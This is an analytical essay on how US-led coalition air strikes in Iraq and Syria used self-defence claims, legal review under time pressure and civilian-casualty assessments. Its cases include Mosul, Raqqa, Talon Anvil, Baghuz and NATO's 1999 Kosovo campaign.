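Waldman and Paradis (2022), in *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*, explain that self-defence strikes are outside the joint targeting process, which deliberate and dynamic strikes both follow. Troops who are about to be overrun can contact an aircraft directly, without a target folder, a collateral damage estimate or a distant officer's permission. They must still obey the law of war.

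A 2018 battle near Deir al-Zour, in eastern Syria, is the clearest case for having a self-defence rule. About 500 pro-government fighters and Russian mercenaries attacked a position held by 40 American special operators. Air strikes killed 200 to 300 of the attackers, and no American was hurt. Waldman and Paradis point out that although the Americans had identified the threat themselves, the orders still appear to have gone through the air operations centre in Qatar.

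American doctrine had long treated a threat to allies as a reason for dynamic targeting, so strikes to help partner troops in trouble did not necessarily need the shorter self-defence route.

### Two strikes in Mosul

Once the authorities declare an enemy force hostile, troops may attack its members without waiting for a hostile act. The coalition could therefore strike ISIS fighters either because they belonged to a hostile force or in response to a hostile act, and two declassified files from November 2016 record strikes of both kinds.

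On 7 November Iraqi troops in Mosul reported fire from two buildings. Surveillance showed two armed men moving down a street about 55 metres away. Staff scanned the area for civilians and saw none. The operations centre in Erbil then attacked the men as members of a declared hostile force, according to the *First Impression Report* (2016) by the coalition's land forces command, CJFLCC-OIR.

On 24 November, observers saw eight armed men firing at friendly forces in eastern Mosul and then entering a building with a large weapon. Two more armed men followed them in. The nearest friendly troops were 320 metres away. According to the Department of Defense file, the officer with target engagement authority approved this strike as "Collective Self-defense of Partner Nation forces". The rules did not require a collateral damage estimate, but an analyst made a hasty one to check that the weapon would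 not damage other buildings. Observers had seen several families near the compound. After the strike they saw women and children running away, including a child who seemed to limp. Reviewers decided that the strike had probably not injured the child.

Partner troops were under fire in both cases, so the danger alone did not determine which label the centre used. The case labelled self-defence still involved an approving officer and surveillance aircraft. However, the label made estimating the harm optional for staff, even though more civilians were nearby than in the other case.

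### Raqqa, June to October 2017

In Raqqa, the ISIS capital in Syria, the ground troops were the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led alliance of militias. The Pentagon later asked RAND to find out why so many civilians had died there, and RAND published *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts* in March 2022. According to Doug Irving's essay for RAND, the study drew on after-action reports, casualty assessments, strike logs and more than 80 interviews with commanders, planners, pilots, aid workers and journalists. RAND's broader study, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), gives the same number of interviews, so the figure may cover both projects.

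The researchers found that the vast majority of air strikes in Raqqa were dynamic. SDF fighters pinned down by snipers asked for a strike, which often left American planners only minutes to assess the target and look for civilians. The planners were "starved of local information" because they had few sources in the city. They depended on aerial video, which could not show people in a basement, and ISIS had hung canopies over the streets to block the view. The SDF's numbers were dwindling, and it often preferred having a whole building destroyed to losing men in a search for one sniper.

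Some of these were self-defence strikes on the SDF's behalf. CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians* reports RAND's finding that the limited time and intelligence available for these strikes increased the risk to civilians. SDF fighters had received one hour of training in the law of war. According to Waldman and Paradis, RAND's broader study found that dynamic and self-defence strikes often lacked an intelligence package, planned weapon selection and a collateral damage estimate.

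By October the fighting had damaged or destroyed an estimated 11,000 buildings and left 60 to 80 per cent of the city uninhabitable. The Pentagon accepted that American strikes and artillery had probably killed 178 civilians. Amnesty International and Airwars had verified 641 deaths on the ground by 2019 and estimated the total at 1,600, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022). Irving gives a later count of 744 identified victims. One coalition strike destroyed a five-storey building with families in its basement and killed at least 32 people, 20 of them children. A week later another strike killed 27 civilians in a nearby building, many of them relatives of the first victims.

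RAND said explicitly that it was not accusing the coalition of breaking the law of war, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). It traced much of the harm to senior officials' decisions, made before the battle, to keep the number of American ground troops small and to have the SDF encircle the city instead of leaving ISIS a way out. Encirclement shortened the campaign, but it trapped residents alongside fighters who had no reason to retreat. Because of the lack of American troops, nobody with the coalition's training could look at a building before a strike on it was requested.

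An officer who had a few minutes to decide on a self-defence strike for an SDF squad under fire may have had no better choice. But, as at al-Jadida, the shortage of time and information was partly the result of a plan that other people had made without time pressure.

The alternative was to push ISIS into emptier country. Al-Monitor's *Pentagon could have done more to prevent casualties in key Syria battle* (2022) quotes RAND's admission that this would have let more fighters escape and might have lengthened the campaign. RAND still thought the risk to civilians in Raqqa and other cities "would clearly have been reduced". That is probably right about the cities, but less certain for any families that fighters took with them, as they had probably done when they left Fallujah in 2016.

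RAND recommended that planners consider whether they could push the enemy out of a city before surrounding it. It also recommended that they use social media to learn about conditions where they have few troops, involve aid groups in planning, and prepare pilots and targeting teams for urban battles. It called for better casualty data, a centre of expertise, and staff in the Pentagon and each command whose only job is to prevent civilian harm. Except for the advice on encirclement, little of this would give an officer more time when a partner is under fire, though some of it would give the officer better information about who lives in the area.

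### Talon Anvil

At the end of 2021 Dave Philipps and other New York Times reporters described Talon Anvil, a strike cell within Task Force 9, the secret special operations unit that ran the American ground war in Syria. Philipps explained the cell's work in Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*. About twenty people, mostly soldiers from the army's Delta Force, worked in three shifts, watching video from up to a dozen drones. Senior enlisted soldiers chose targets. They might serve for only three months, and people who worked with them noticed that bad strikes sometimes came in clusters, perhaps when a new team took over.

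Philipps estimated that the cell launched "something like 80% or 90%" of the strikes, but added that nobody outside had an exact number. The Times reported that by late 2018 about 80 per cent of the strikes Task Force 9 called in were claimed as self-defence. Waldman and Paradis wrongly give this second figure as a share of all American sorties. If both figures held for the same period, between 64 and 72 per cent of all the strikes would have used the shorter route. That is a rough guess, because Philipps's figure is an estimate for the war in general and the Times figure covers only its later part.

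According to Philipps's sources, the cell began to describe most of its strikes as self-defence, including attacks far behind the front line, because the officer who held engagement authority too often said no or told it to wait. The task force's soldiers usually only advised and were well behind the front, so most of these claims must have been based on danger to the SDF.

Before dawn one day in March 2017, the cell told a drone team that it wanted to use every weapon on board that day. The team was watching Karama, a farming village where nothing was moving. The cell had intelligence that one building was an ISIS command centre. The drone's sensors picked up no enemy radios or telephones there, and the team wanted to wait a few hours. But the cell ordered a 500-pound bomb dropped on the building. The team then watched women and children stumble out, and counted more than two dozen people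 dead or seriously injured. Allied troops were not due to enter the area for another week. When the Times gave Central Command the date and place, Central Command replied that the strike had never happened.

Special operators reportedly also claimed self-defence for a 2017 attack on the Tabqa Dam, on the Euphrates, though it is unclear how the military formally classified the strike. The dam was on a no-strike list, and analysts had concluded that any strike near it should use only small weapons. According to the Times, as cited by Waldman and Paradis, the operators worked directly with a bomber crew to drop three 2,000-pound bombs on it, which surprised the air operations centre.

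Some pilots refused to carry out strikes, and intelligence analysts in the United States phoned the cell to argue. CIA officers alleged that in about ten incidents the task force had hit targets knowing that civilians would die. The Pentagon's inspector general investigated, and a former task force officer said the secret report found all of those strikes legal.

People who opposed particular strikes had reason to remember the worst ones, and most of them spoke anonymously. Philipps also reported the cell's best defence, that its aggression helped end a brutal occupation in four years when a more cautious campaign might have taken eight. That is an argument for a high tempo, but it doesn't explain why the cell would call a strike on a sleeping village self-defence, if it did.

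### Baghuz, 18 March 2019

By March 2019 the last ISIS fighters and their families were in a camp of tents, vehicles and dug-out bunkers beside the Euphrates. The coalition had besieged it for weeks, and 29,000 people, most of them women and children, had surrendered in six weeks. Drone operators watched the camp day and night and knew where groups of women and children went each day.

ISIS counterattacked before dawn on 18 March. According to Central Command, hundreds of fighters took part, some wearing suicide vests, and by mid-morning the coalition's drones had fired all their missiles. At about ten the SDF reported that they were in danger of being overrun. The task force's one remaining drone, which was unarmed, followed a group of fighters to the part of the camp where women and children were sheltering. A special forces officer studied its standard-definition video, saw no civilians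 and called in an F-15E. The jet dropped a 500-pound bomb and, about five minutes later, two 2,000-pound bombs. The task force logged the strike as self-defence.

A second American drone, with a high-definition camera, was filming the same riverbank for the air operations centre in Qatar. The staff there did not know a strike was coming. They saw two or three men with rifles, who did not seem to be fighting, and a large group of women, children and wounded people lying in rows under blankets. When the first bomb hit, one analyst asked in the chat who had dropped it. Another answered, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." The later bombs fell on people trying to get away.

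Central Command said the task force had not known the better drone was there. If so, the task force's secrecy had cut off the officer deciding whether to bomb the crowd from the people who could see it. A call to Qatar through the normal channel would have taken time, but the officer would probably have learned from it what the drone showed.

The two accounts also differ on the threat. Central Command counted 16 dead fighters, while the witnesses in Qatar saw two or three armed men, though others could have been under tarpaulins or in bunkers. The counterattack seems to have been real, but the fighters had moved to where the families were, and it is unclear whether they were still attacking. The case for self-defence is weakest for the two larger bombs, because there had been five minutes to look at who was running.

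### The legal officer's complaint

Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, the air force lawyer on duty in Qatar, ordered the crews to preserve their video and reported the strike to his superiors as a possible war crime. He also passed on a concern that the task force was adding details to the strike log to justify the claim of self-defence. The unit that had ordered the strike made the only immediate assessment and concluded that the bombing was lawful and had killed few civilians.

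Korsak then contacted the air force's criminal investigators, who told him they would probably not look into it. He wrote to his command's chief legal officer in May 2019 and to the Pentagon's inspector general in August. A team in the inspector general's office that included Gene Tate, a former navy officer, found the allegation "extremely credible". Tate obtained video from several drones but could not find any from the one the task force had used. He received two copies of the casualty report. In one, a task force lawyer and an operations officer had written that a violation of the law of war might have taken place. The copy from Central Command did not contain that opinion.

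Tate said that his supervisors would not sign a memo alerting the authorities, that editors cut Baghuz from the office's report, and that he lost his job in October 2020 for complaining. The inspector general's office disputed this. It said it had told Central Command soon after Korsak's complaint, and criminal investigators 14 months later. Tate and Korsak both wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2021.

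The military first acknowledged the strike that November, when the Times sent Central Command its findings. Central Command said the bombs had killed 80 people: 16 fighters, four civilians and 60 it could not classify, partly because women and children in ISIS sometimes took up arms. Military lawyers told Philipps that anyone not positively identified as an enemy counts as a civilian, which would make the civilian toll 64.

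### What the Army review accepted and rejected

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then appointed General Michael Garrett to review the case. Garrett's team of 20 read 124 documents and 25 reports and watched 29 hours of video. The Pentagon published only a summary, U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022).

Garrett found that the ground force commander had confirmed the hostile act or intent, had repeatedly received assurances that no civilians were in the strike areas, and had relied, through no fault of his own, on data that was "not fully accurate". He therefore concluded that the strikes were necessary and proportionate, and broke neither the rules of engagement nor the law of war. According to Waldman and Paradis, the SDF fighters who had reported that no civilians were there were also the people asking for help.

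Garrett accepted part of the criticism about reporting. The first casualty review and the later investigation had both missed their deadlines, and nobody had taken the administrative steps to close the case, so it never appeared in the reports to Congress. The case was still open in May 2022, more than three years after the strike. An insider quoted by Common Dreams (2022) objected to the word "delayed", saying, "We believe there was no reporting."

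Garrett found no evidence that anyone had tried to hide the strike, and he dismissed the Times' allegations of wrongdoing. He agreed with an earlier decision that Korsak's complaint was unsubstantiated, and said that some of the complaint's assertions rested on false or inaccurate information. He saw no inherent conflict of interest in the way the military investigates civilian casualties. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, VOA reported.

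He may be right about the commander, given what the commander had been told. But the published summary gives no death toll, and it doesn't mention the high-definition drone or identify the false assertions. Human Rights Watch (2022) called it deeply deficient, and CIVIC (2022), a group that works to protect civilians in war, asked for the full report. Garrett had also led the army's forces in the region until ten days before the strike, according to Army Times' *Four-star to review 2019 Syria strike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021). Nothing suggests he had a part in the strike, but appointing an outsider would have been easier to defend.

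### Telling use from abuse

A false claim of self-defence does not by itself make a strike unlawful. ISIS fighters were lawful targets whether or not they were attacking anyone, so a cell could misuse the label to escape review and still hit a legitimate target with acceptable harm. This may explain why the inspector general found that the strikes that worried the CIA were legal, while the people who watched them thought the cell was cheating. Misusing the label would still be an abuse, because it would evade the checks meant to catch unlawful strikes.

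A high share of self-defence claims does not prove abuse either. The SDF did most of the fighting, and in a campaign of constant ground combat many strikes would have protected troops in danger. To tell justified claims from unjustified ones, someone would need to know, for each strike, how far the target was from friendly troops, whether anyone was shooting, and how long the aircraft had been watching. The Mosul file from 24 November contains most of this, including the distance of 320 metres. No comparable set of files is public for Talon Anvil, and the Pentagon has withheld the video and the full review for Baghuz. Outsiders can say with some confidence that the Karama strike, as its witnesses described it, was not self-defence, but they cannot say how many of the other strikes were.

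Waldman and Paradis cite RAND's finding that the coalition's own civilian casualty team received much less video from self-defence strikes than from planned ones. They propose an automatic audit of every strike that skips the normal process, so that a unit could still act at once but would have to justify its claim of self-defence afterwards. This is a good idea if the auditors come from outside the unit and can see everything the aircraft recorded, but the first assessment at Baghuz met neither condition.

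## Legal review when strikes are many or fast

Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, the lawyer on duty in Qatar when the bombs fell on Baghuz, could not advise on the strike because his operations centre did not know it was coming. In most strikes a lawyer can advise beforehand, but the usefulness of that advice depends mainly on how much the lawyer knows about the target and how much time there is to ask questions.

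### What the lawyer does

Legal advice on individual targets became routine only recently. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* quotes a former Israeli military lawyer who said that in the 1990s it was "unheard of" to have a lawyer in an operational planning meeting. The Americans started a little earlier. Deptula (2023) recalled in *Remarks for National Security Law Conference* that he had a lawyer in the cell where he planned the 1991 air attacks on Iraq.

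In a planned strike, the lawyer's work starts with the target list. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Integration of Legal Support in the Air Operations Center*, lawyers check proposed targets, weapons and tactics against the law of war, the rules of engagement and national policy, and help staff draft the daily tasking order. For the imaginary corps headquarters in the office building, the lawyer would read the target folder, ask what evidence shows that the corps staff still work there, and then advise whether the expected harm in the flats across the street was excessive.

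Todd Huntley is a Navy lawyer who advised special operations task forces between 2006 and 2016. In *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, Huntley (2022) explains that in a strike cell he often only asked questions, such as how old the intelligence was and what connected a person or building to the enemy. He asked staff for "specific and articulable facts", and found that making analysts explain their reasoning helped to expose gaps. He also asked whether another weapon could achieve the same purpose with less harm.

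A lawyer in a cell may have only minutes to review a strike, and so needs to know the operation already. Huntley thinks a lawyer who sits in an office waiting for questions has failed. The Air Force tells its lawyers to give critical advice on dynamic targets "immediately" and expects them to make sure that the right person has approved the strike.

Huntley doubts that a car driving miles from friendly forces, the New York Times' example of hostile intent, would be enough by itself to justify a strike. He would have wanted more evidence, such as an intercepted conversation about an attack or signs that the car had just left a known bomb factory. He describes how a careful cell would work, but his experience ended before the strikes at Karama and Baghuz. In self-defence strikes, he adds, the commander on the ground has no lawyer present, though the operations centre that coordinates the aircraft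 usually does.

The lawyer cannot veto the commander's decision. *The Ultimate Lawyer Is the Commander*, a piece in the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya that relays an article in The Economist, quotes a former American commander as saying that a lawyer doesn't tell him "You can't do that" but explains the consequences. A commander presumably still takes an objection seriously, because overruling it carries a personal legal risk.

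General John Murray, who commanded an American division in Afghanistan, told Breaking Defense that "the lawyer always got a say" when officers gathered around the map. Those discussions usually took some time, and he expected fewer opportunities for them in future wars.

### More targets than the lawyers can read

If N lawyers each work H hours a day and T targets arrive each day, the average time available to review each target is N × H ÷ T. In an invented example, four lawyers who each spend ten hours a day on review would have 40 hours to divide among that day's targets.

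| Targets a day | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1 hour |
| 200 | 12 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2.4 minutes |

The number of targets in the bottom row is realistic. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that the United States credits software with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. The 2.4 minutes depends on the invented number of lawyers, so it is not an estimate for that war.

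Averages also hide the busiest periods. If three requests reach a strike cell's only lawyer in the same ten minutes, the lawyer has about three minutes for each, even if the rest of the night is quiet.

To give each of 1,000 targets a full hour of legal review, the command would need a hundred lawyers. But the trend is toward smaller targeting staffs. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, software that speeds up targeting, needed only twenty people for work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If software speeds up everything except legal review, the rest of the staff will have to wait for the lawyers.

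One possible result is a queue like the one in Kosovo. If the four lawyers insist on an hour for each target and 200 targets arrive every day, the backlog grows by 160 a day. After ten days it holds 1,600 targets, or forty days' work. A queue preserves the standard of review, but the evidence gets older in the meantime, and the enemy may move out.

The lawyers could instead shorten each review. In 2.4 minutes a lawyer can check that the file contains a collateral damage estimate and the right signatures, but hardly has time to call the analyst and ask how they located the building. That question would have exposed the mistake about the Belgrade embassy.

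A more sensible way to save time is to sort the targets by risk. If the lawyers spend one minute on each of 900 apparently simple targets, they use 15 of their 40 hours and have 15 minutes for each of the other hundred. This depends on sorting the files correctly. The reviewers in 1999 thought the embassy was an ordinary government office, so it might well have gone into the simple pile.

Lawyers can also approve a whole class of targets at once. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, contrasts a legal judgement about one person or bridge with a judgement about a class, such as all active members of an armed group. American forces make the second kind of judgement when they declare an enemy force hostile, as they did with ISIS.

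The lawyer then reviews the rule once, however many targets it covers. But somebody still has to choose how to decide who belongs to the class, choose which features count as evidence, apply them to each person and find that person. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at each of these stages. A lawyer who has approved only the class has not checked the later stages, and if the features are badly chosen, the same mistake will recur throughout the list.

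Finally, a command can delegate approval, as the coalition did in Iraq. More approvers can handle more strikes, but delegation increases the capacity for legal review only if the new approvers have their own lawyers with time for the work.

### Whether a commander can plead a lack of time

The law requires attackers to take only precautions that are feasible in the circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether those circumstances include the pace of strikes when the attacker chose that pace.

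Captain Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, argues for taking urgency into account in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). She writes about counterfire, in which artillery shells the enemy guns that have just fired on it, before they can move. The Pentagon's law of war manual recognises that the time available affects what precautions a commander can take. She concludes that a commander who decides in good faith may act on incomplete information and with fewer precautions. Watson's *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (2026) likewise describes the legal duty as deciding in good faith on the information available, even under time pressure.

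Ezekannagha argues that when a commander has more time, more thorough checks become feasible and the commander has to make them, so speed is not a general excuse. She also thinks that software can be a precaution, because it lets staff consider more information in the same few minutes. She argues that officers who have such a tool need to understand it and question its assumptions, or they may not be acting in good faith.

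Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes the opposing case. It accepts that what is feasible depends on circumstances, but argues that a party should not be able to "manufacture the very time pressure" it then uses as an excuse. On this view, a force that chooses a method of warfare that leaves too little time to verify targets remains responsible for the checks it missed. The organisation wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions.

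Armed forces can also choose to slow down to reduce civilian casualties, a technique that Wavell Room, a British forum on military affairs, calls "tactical patience".

A quick decision about a gun that is shelling friendly troops can be justified under both arguments, because the enemy's fire limits the time for review. They differ on a target such as a warehouse that will still be there next week but gets two minutes of review because the day's list has 999 other targets. Human Rights Watch has the stronger argument here, since nothing about the warehouse prevents another hour of checking.

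The best reply is that speed has military value in itself. In 1991 Deptula aimed to paralyse Iraq's leadership and command, and an enemy that loses many command posts in one night may recover more slowly than one that loses them over a month. Whether a precaution is practicable depends partly on military considerations, so the value of speed can justify some haste. This argument applies to targets that matter more if they are hit together, such as air defence radars, and much less to the warehouse. A commander who relies on urgency should be able to explain what harm a delay would have done.

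Some cases are mixed. At al-Jadida the snipers made the decision urgent, but Iraqi commanders had chosen when to advance.

### How the Yugoslavia tribunal's committee judged the 1999 campaign

In May 1999, while NATO was still bombing, the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, set up a committee to advise whether the campaign required a criminal investigation. The committee recommended against one in a report published in June 2000, and Carla Del Ponte, then the prosecutor, accepted the advice.

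The committee recognised that judging proportionality means comparing unlike things. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably value military gains and civilian lives differently, and that even commanders would disagree in close cases. It therefore suggested using the judgement of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard. It added that in many cases reasonable commanders would agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate. The test gives considerable weight to the military's own view and leaves wide discretion in doubtful cases.

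The committee called the duty to verify targets "high but not absolute". A commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence and direct forces to use the technical means available. This supports Human Rights Watch's argument, because part of the duty applies before time runs short.

The committee also said that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily make them inadequate. That is a fair way to judge a system run by fallible people, but it does not measure the total harm. By the committee's figures, NATO released 23,614 munitions and killed about 500 civilians, roughly one for every 47 munitions. At the same rate, ten times as many munitions would kill about 5,000 civilians, even with precautions that worked just as well.

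In January 2000, one of the tribunal's trial chambers suggested that repeated attacks, each of doubtful legality, might together break the law. The committee read this narrowly. In its view, a series of lawful attacks does not become a crime merely because there are many of them.

The committee's hardest case on timing was the bombing of a railway bridge at the Grdelica gorge in Serbia on 12 April 1999. A passenger train came onto the bridge while the first bomb was in the air. The committee thought the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. The crew then circled back and aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, but it also hit the train. At least ten people died.

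Committee members disagreed about whether the second bomb was reckless, though all opposed an investigation. Clark had explained that the pilot believed he still had to accomplish his mission. But the bridge was a fixed target, and nothing in Clark's account suggests that it had to be destroyed immediately.

The committee found that neither the crews nor the commanders who attacked the refugee convoy near Djakovica had been reckless enough to sustain criminal charges. It said the attack stopped as soon as crews became aware of civilians. By its own reconstruction, about twenty minutes passed between a doubt about the convoy's size and the order to suspend the attacks.

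The committee held that the bomber crew that struck the Chinese embassy bore no responsibility, because others had given them the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The offence requires intention or recklessness, not simple negligence, so the conclusion about the crew is hard to fault. The conclusion about the leaders is less convincing. The committee had said that commanders must have an effective system for evaluating intelligence, but it did not apply that duty to the reviews that missed the error. On this reasoning, a serious mistake can pass through several organisations without anyone being criminally responsible for the result.

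Amnesty International (2000) welcomed the decision to publish the reasoning but criticised the evidence behind it. The committee had relied on documents and had not spoken to anyone who directed or carried out the bombing, and NATO had answered its specific questions only in general terms. The committee thought investigations were unlikely to produce enough evidence for charges, but Amnesty objected that the committee had not explained why the evidence would be so hard to obtain. In *NATO violations must be investigated*, Amnesty also complained that the way NATO selected and assigned targets seemed to confuse legal responsibility.

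They disagreed most about the headquarters of the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade, where a NATO attack killed about sixteen civilians on 23 April 1999. The committee considered the attack lawful insofar as it was meant to disrupt military communications. It found the legal basis "more debatable" if the purpose was to stop propaganda, but it treated that as a secondary aim. Amnesty replied that NATO officials had told it in February 2000 that they attacked this building because the broadcaster was a propaganda organ. The officials said the explanation about military relay stations concerned other sites. Amnesty therefore regarded the strike as an attack on a civilian object, which is a war crime if intentional.

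If the officials described the attack correctly, the committee based its reasoning on a factual error. Clark defended the strike partly by saying that lawyers in many countries had "validated" it. The strike was planned and there was time for legal review, so haste cannot explain the disagreement.

When Amnesty repeated its charge years later, a NATO official said the tribunal had found that the alliance had no case to answer, according to HeraldNet's *NATO bombing of Serbian TV 'war crime,' Amnesty International says*. The committee had only advised against investigating, because in each case the law was unclear or sufficient evidence was unlikely to be found. It did not find that every strike was lawful.

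### The dismissals of February 2025

On 21 February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the judge advocates general, or top uniformed lawyers, of the US Army and Air Force, Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer. The Navy's top lawyer had retired a few weeks before, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*, so all three posts were then vacant. Many reports had counted the Navy vacancy as a third dismissal.

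Hegseth said he saw the fired top military lawyers as potential "roadblocks to orders", ABC 17 News reported. According to ABA Journal's *Top military lawyers are fired; will replacements allow more aggressive battlefield approach?*, the New York Times described the firings as the start of an effort to build a more aggressive force, "potentially less hindered by the laws of armed conflict".

American law bars Defense Department officials from interfering with the advice that a judge advocate general gives to the service's leaders, or that lawyers in military units give to their commanders, as Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. She argued that the dismissals would have a chilling effect on all of these lawyers. The department's general counsels, by contrast, are political appointees, and *Is independent, nonpartisan legal advice from military lawyers on the chopping block?*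 (2025), on a Duke University blog, explains that their duties are whatever their secretary prescribes.

In March 2026 Hegseth ordered a review of the military's legal offices in the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions to Enhance Legal Support* (2026). According to Joint Base San Antonio, he said the offices had grown "bloated" and had pulled lawyers away from advising commanders in places where "seconds and minutes count". If the review moves lawyers from desk jobs to operations centres, they will have more time for each target. But an insider told Defense One (2026) that the aim was probably to shift more legal decisions to the general counsels.

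There is little public evidence of how the dismissals have affected strikes. After American forces attacked suspected drug boats later in 2025, the Pentagon said it had consulted its general counsel and the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* could not establish whether the services' top lawyers had played any part. Their absence would be weak evidence of an effect, because they mainly advise the leaders of their own services and do not sit in strike cells.

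Any effect on strike cells would probably be indirect. A young lawyer who has seen two generals lose their jobs as "roadblocks" may ask fewer questions when a commander is in a hurry. Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law*, argues that lawyers in tactical units already faced institutional obstacles to preventing misuse of the military. Because there is no record of questions lawyers don't ask, outsiders trying to detect a change would need to know how often lawyers objected to strikes before and after February 2025, and how often commanders took their advice.

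## How the coalition counted civilian deaths after strikes

When somebody reported that a coalition strike in Iraq or Syria had killed civilians, military staff reviewed whether the report was more likely true than not, a process called a credibility assessment. The coalition has accepted 1,475 civilian deaths. Airwars' *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* gives a range of 8,264 to 13,360. The official count was commanders' main evidence of whether their casualty estimates and approval rules were working, so deaths missing from it could affect later strikes.

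### From a report to a verdict

A year into the bombing, Central Command had admitted two civilian deaths, while monitoring groups estimated hundreds (The Intercept, *Report Finds Hundreds of Civilians Killed in U.S.-Led Bombing of ISIS*, 2015). Central Command set up an assessment team in 2016, and the coalition's headquarters took over the work that December (Al Jazeera, *US military releases data on civilian harm in war on ISIL*).

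If a pilot or video analyst noticed possible casualties, the case went straight to a full assessment. Reports from outsiders, who supplied most of them, first had to pass a checklist. A copy survives in a declassified file, CJTF-OIR's *CIVCAS Allegation Closure Report, Allegation No. 301* (2017). (CJTF-OIR is the coalition's headquarters, and CIVCAS stands for civilian casualties.)

The officer on duty checked whether the report came with photographs or video of casualties, named at least a neighbourhood, and gave a date within 48 hours. A report without such images could still pass if it gave the day and the exact building, or if it had a high-quality source or three independent ones. The officer then needed enough detail to place the incident within half a kilometre before searching the strike logs for a match. If none matched, the officer closed the case.

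If there was a match, the command concerned wrote the full assessment using the target file, the strike video and the typed chat between the aircrew and the strike cell. A lawyer reviewed the result, and a general chose one of three verdicts: credible with a further investigation, credible without one, or not credible.

The coalition's "not credible" category included claims with too little information to conclude that a strike had probably harmed civilians, according to a monthly report archived by Airwars. The label therefore didn't necessarily mean that staff had found a claim to be false. Missing evidence always counted against a claim, even when the military had failed to collect or keep that evidence.

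### Eighty-two seconds of video

The file with the checklist concerns a planned strike early on 6 January 2017 in al-Zirai, a district of Mosul. Staff believed the target was a headquarters and lodging for foreign ISIS fighters. Their collateral damage estimate ended at the fourth level with a low rating, so they expected no civilian casualties. ISIS's news agency was the first to claim that civilians had died.

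Staff quickly found the strike in the log. The video lasted 1 minute and 22 seconds and showed no civilians. The chat continued for several minutes after the recording stopped. Observers reported up to 15 men coming out of nearby buildings and one wounded man being helped from the ruins. Reviewers took the wounded man for a fighter who lived there.

Major General Joseph Martin approved a verdict of "not credible" in March. The reasons given in the file were that nothing visible in the strike indicated civilian casualties and that the assessment before the strike had found no civilians in the target. The second reason was circular, because the review was supposed to test that assessment.

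In fact, the bombs had hit the homes of three families. The journalist Azmat Khan investigated on the ground and found that the strike had killed 16 civilians and left ISIS buildings down the street untouched. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, a New York Times study of the military's assessments, Khan (2021) points out that rescuers often waited before approaching a bombed building because they feared a second strike, so they would not appear in an 82-second recording.

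At the end of April, the coalition announced that none of its strikes in the area matched the report, although its closure report had identified one a month earlier. Air force analysts later told The New York Times that the nearest logged strike was about 20 metres from the houses. The coalition reopened the case in August 2017, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge the deaths until September 2020.

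### When nobody had recorded the strike

Some strikes left no video. Airwars passed on reports that heavy strikes on Mosul on 27 and 28 December 2016 had killed around 20 people. In its file on the case, the Department of Defense identified two strikes on a suspected car-bomb factory as possible causes. The sensor on the surveillance aircraft watching them did not record strikes. The reviewer asked the attacking squadron for its video and searched a database of mission reports, but found nothing.

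The reviewer then argued that if that many civilians had died, the people watching live would almost certainly have said so. The coalition's map also showed another strike that neither the strike cell nor the headquarters had a record of, and the reviewer could not explain why. The verdict was again "not credible", though the reviewer recommended reopening the case if more information appeared.

The argument about live observers was weak. On 13 January 2017, a drone struck a building where three families were sheltering in al-Faisaliya, one of the districts named in the December reports. Khan reports that the first weapon malfunctioned and the building only partly collapsed. A later review of the imagery showed four adults and four children moving in the rubble. Nobody on the strike team reported them, and the drone struck again. The review was able to find the eight civilian deaths only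 because the strike had been recorded.

Video was also poor evidence of who had been indoors. A UN report linked 19 deaths to the strike of 14 January on two supposed ISIS buildings in west Mosul. The Department of Defense kept only the first four minutes of the video taken after the strike, which would not have shown anyone still under the rubble. An analyst thought an injured man had come from the rubble, and the reviewers reasoned that he was probably a fighter because they had assessed that only ISIS used the buildings.

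In another case from Mosul, on 7 November 2016, the reviewers had good video but had to decide whether one of the dead was a civilian. About seven seconds after an aircraft fired at two armed men, a third man stepped out from behind a tree and talked to one of them until the weapon hit. The CJFLCC-OIR report counted him as a fighter because of how he talked with the others and how three more men handled the bodies afterwards. It recorded three enemy dead and no civilians. Ten seconds of conversation is slight evidence that he belonged to ISIS, though he may well have. Under the rule that military lawyers described after Baghuz, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

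Reviewers could find serious mistakes when they had better images than the strike team. In November 2015, analysts in Qatar watched 17 minutes of grainy footage on a large high-definition screen and recognised that an "unknown heavy object" a man had dragged into a building in Ramadi was a child. In another case, six months of images showed that a supposed ISIS explosives factory near Raqqa was probably a cotton gin.

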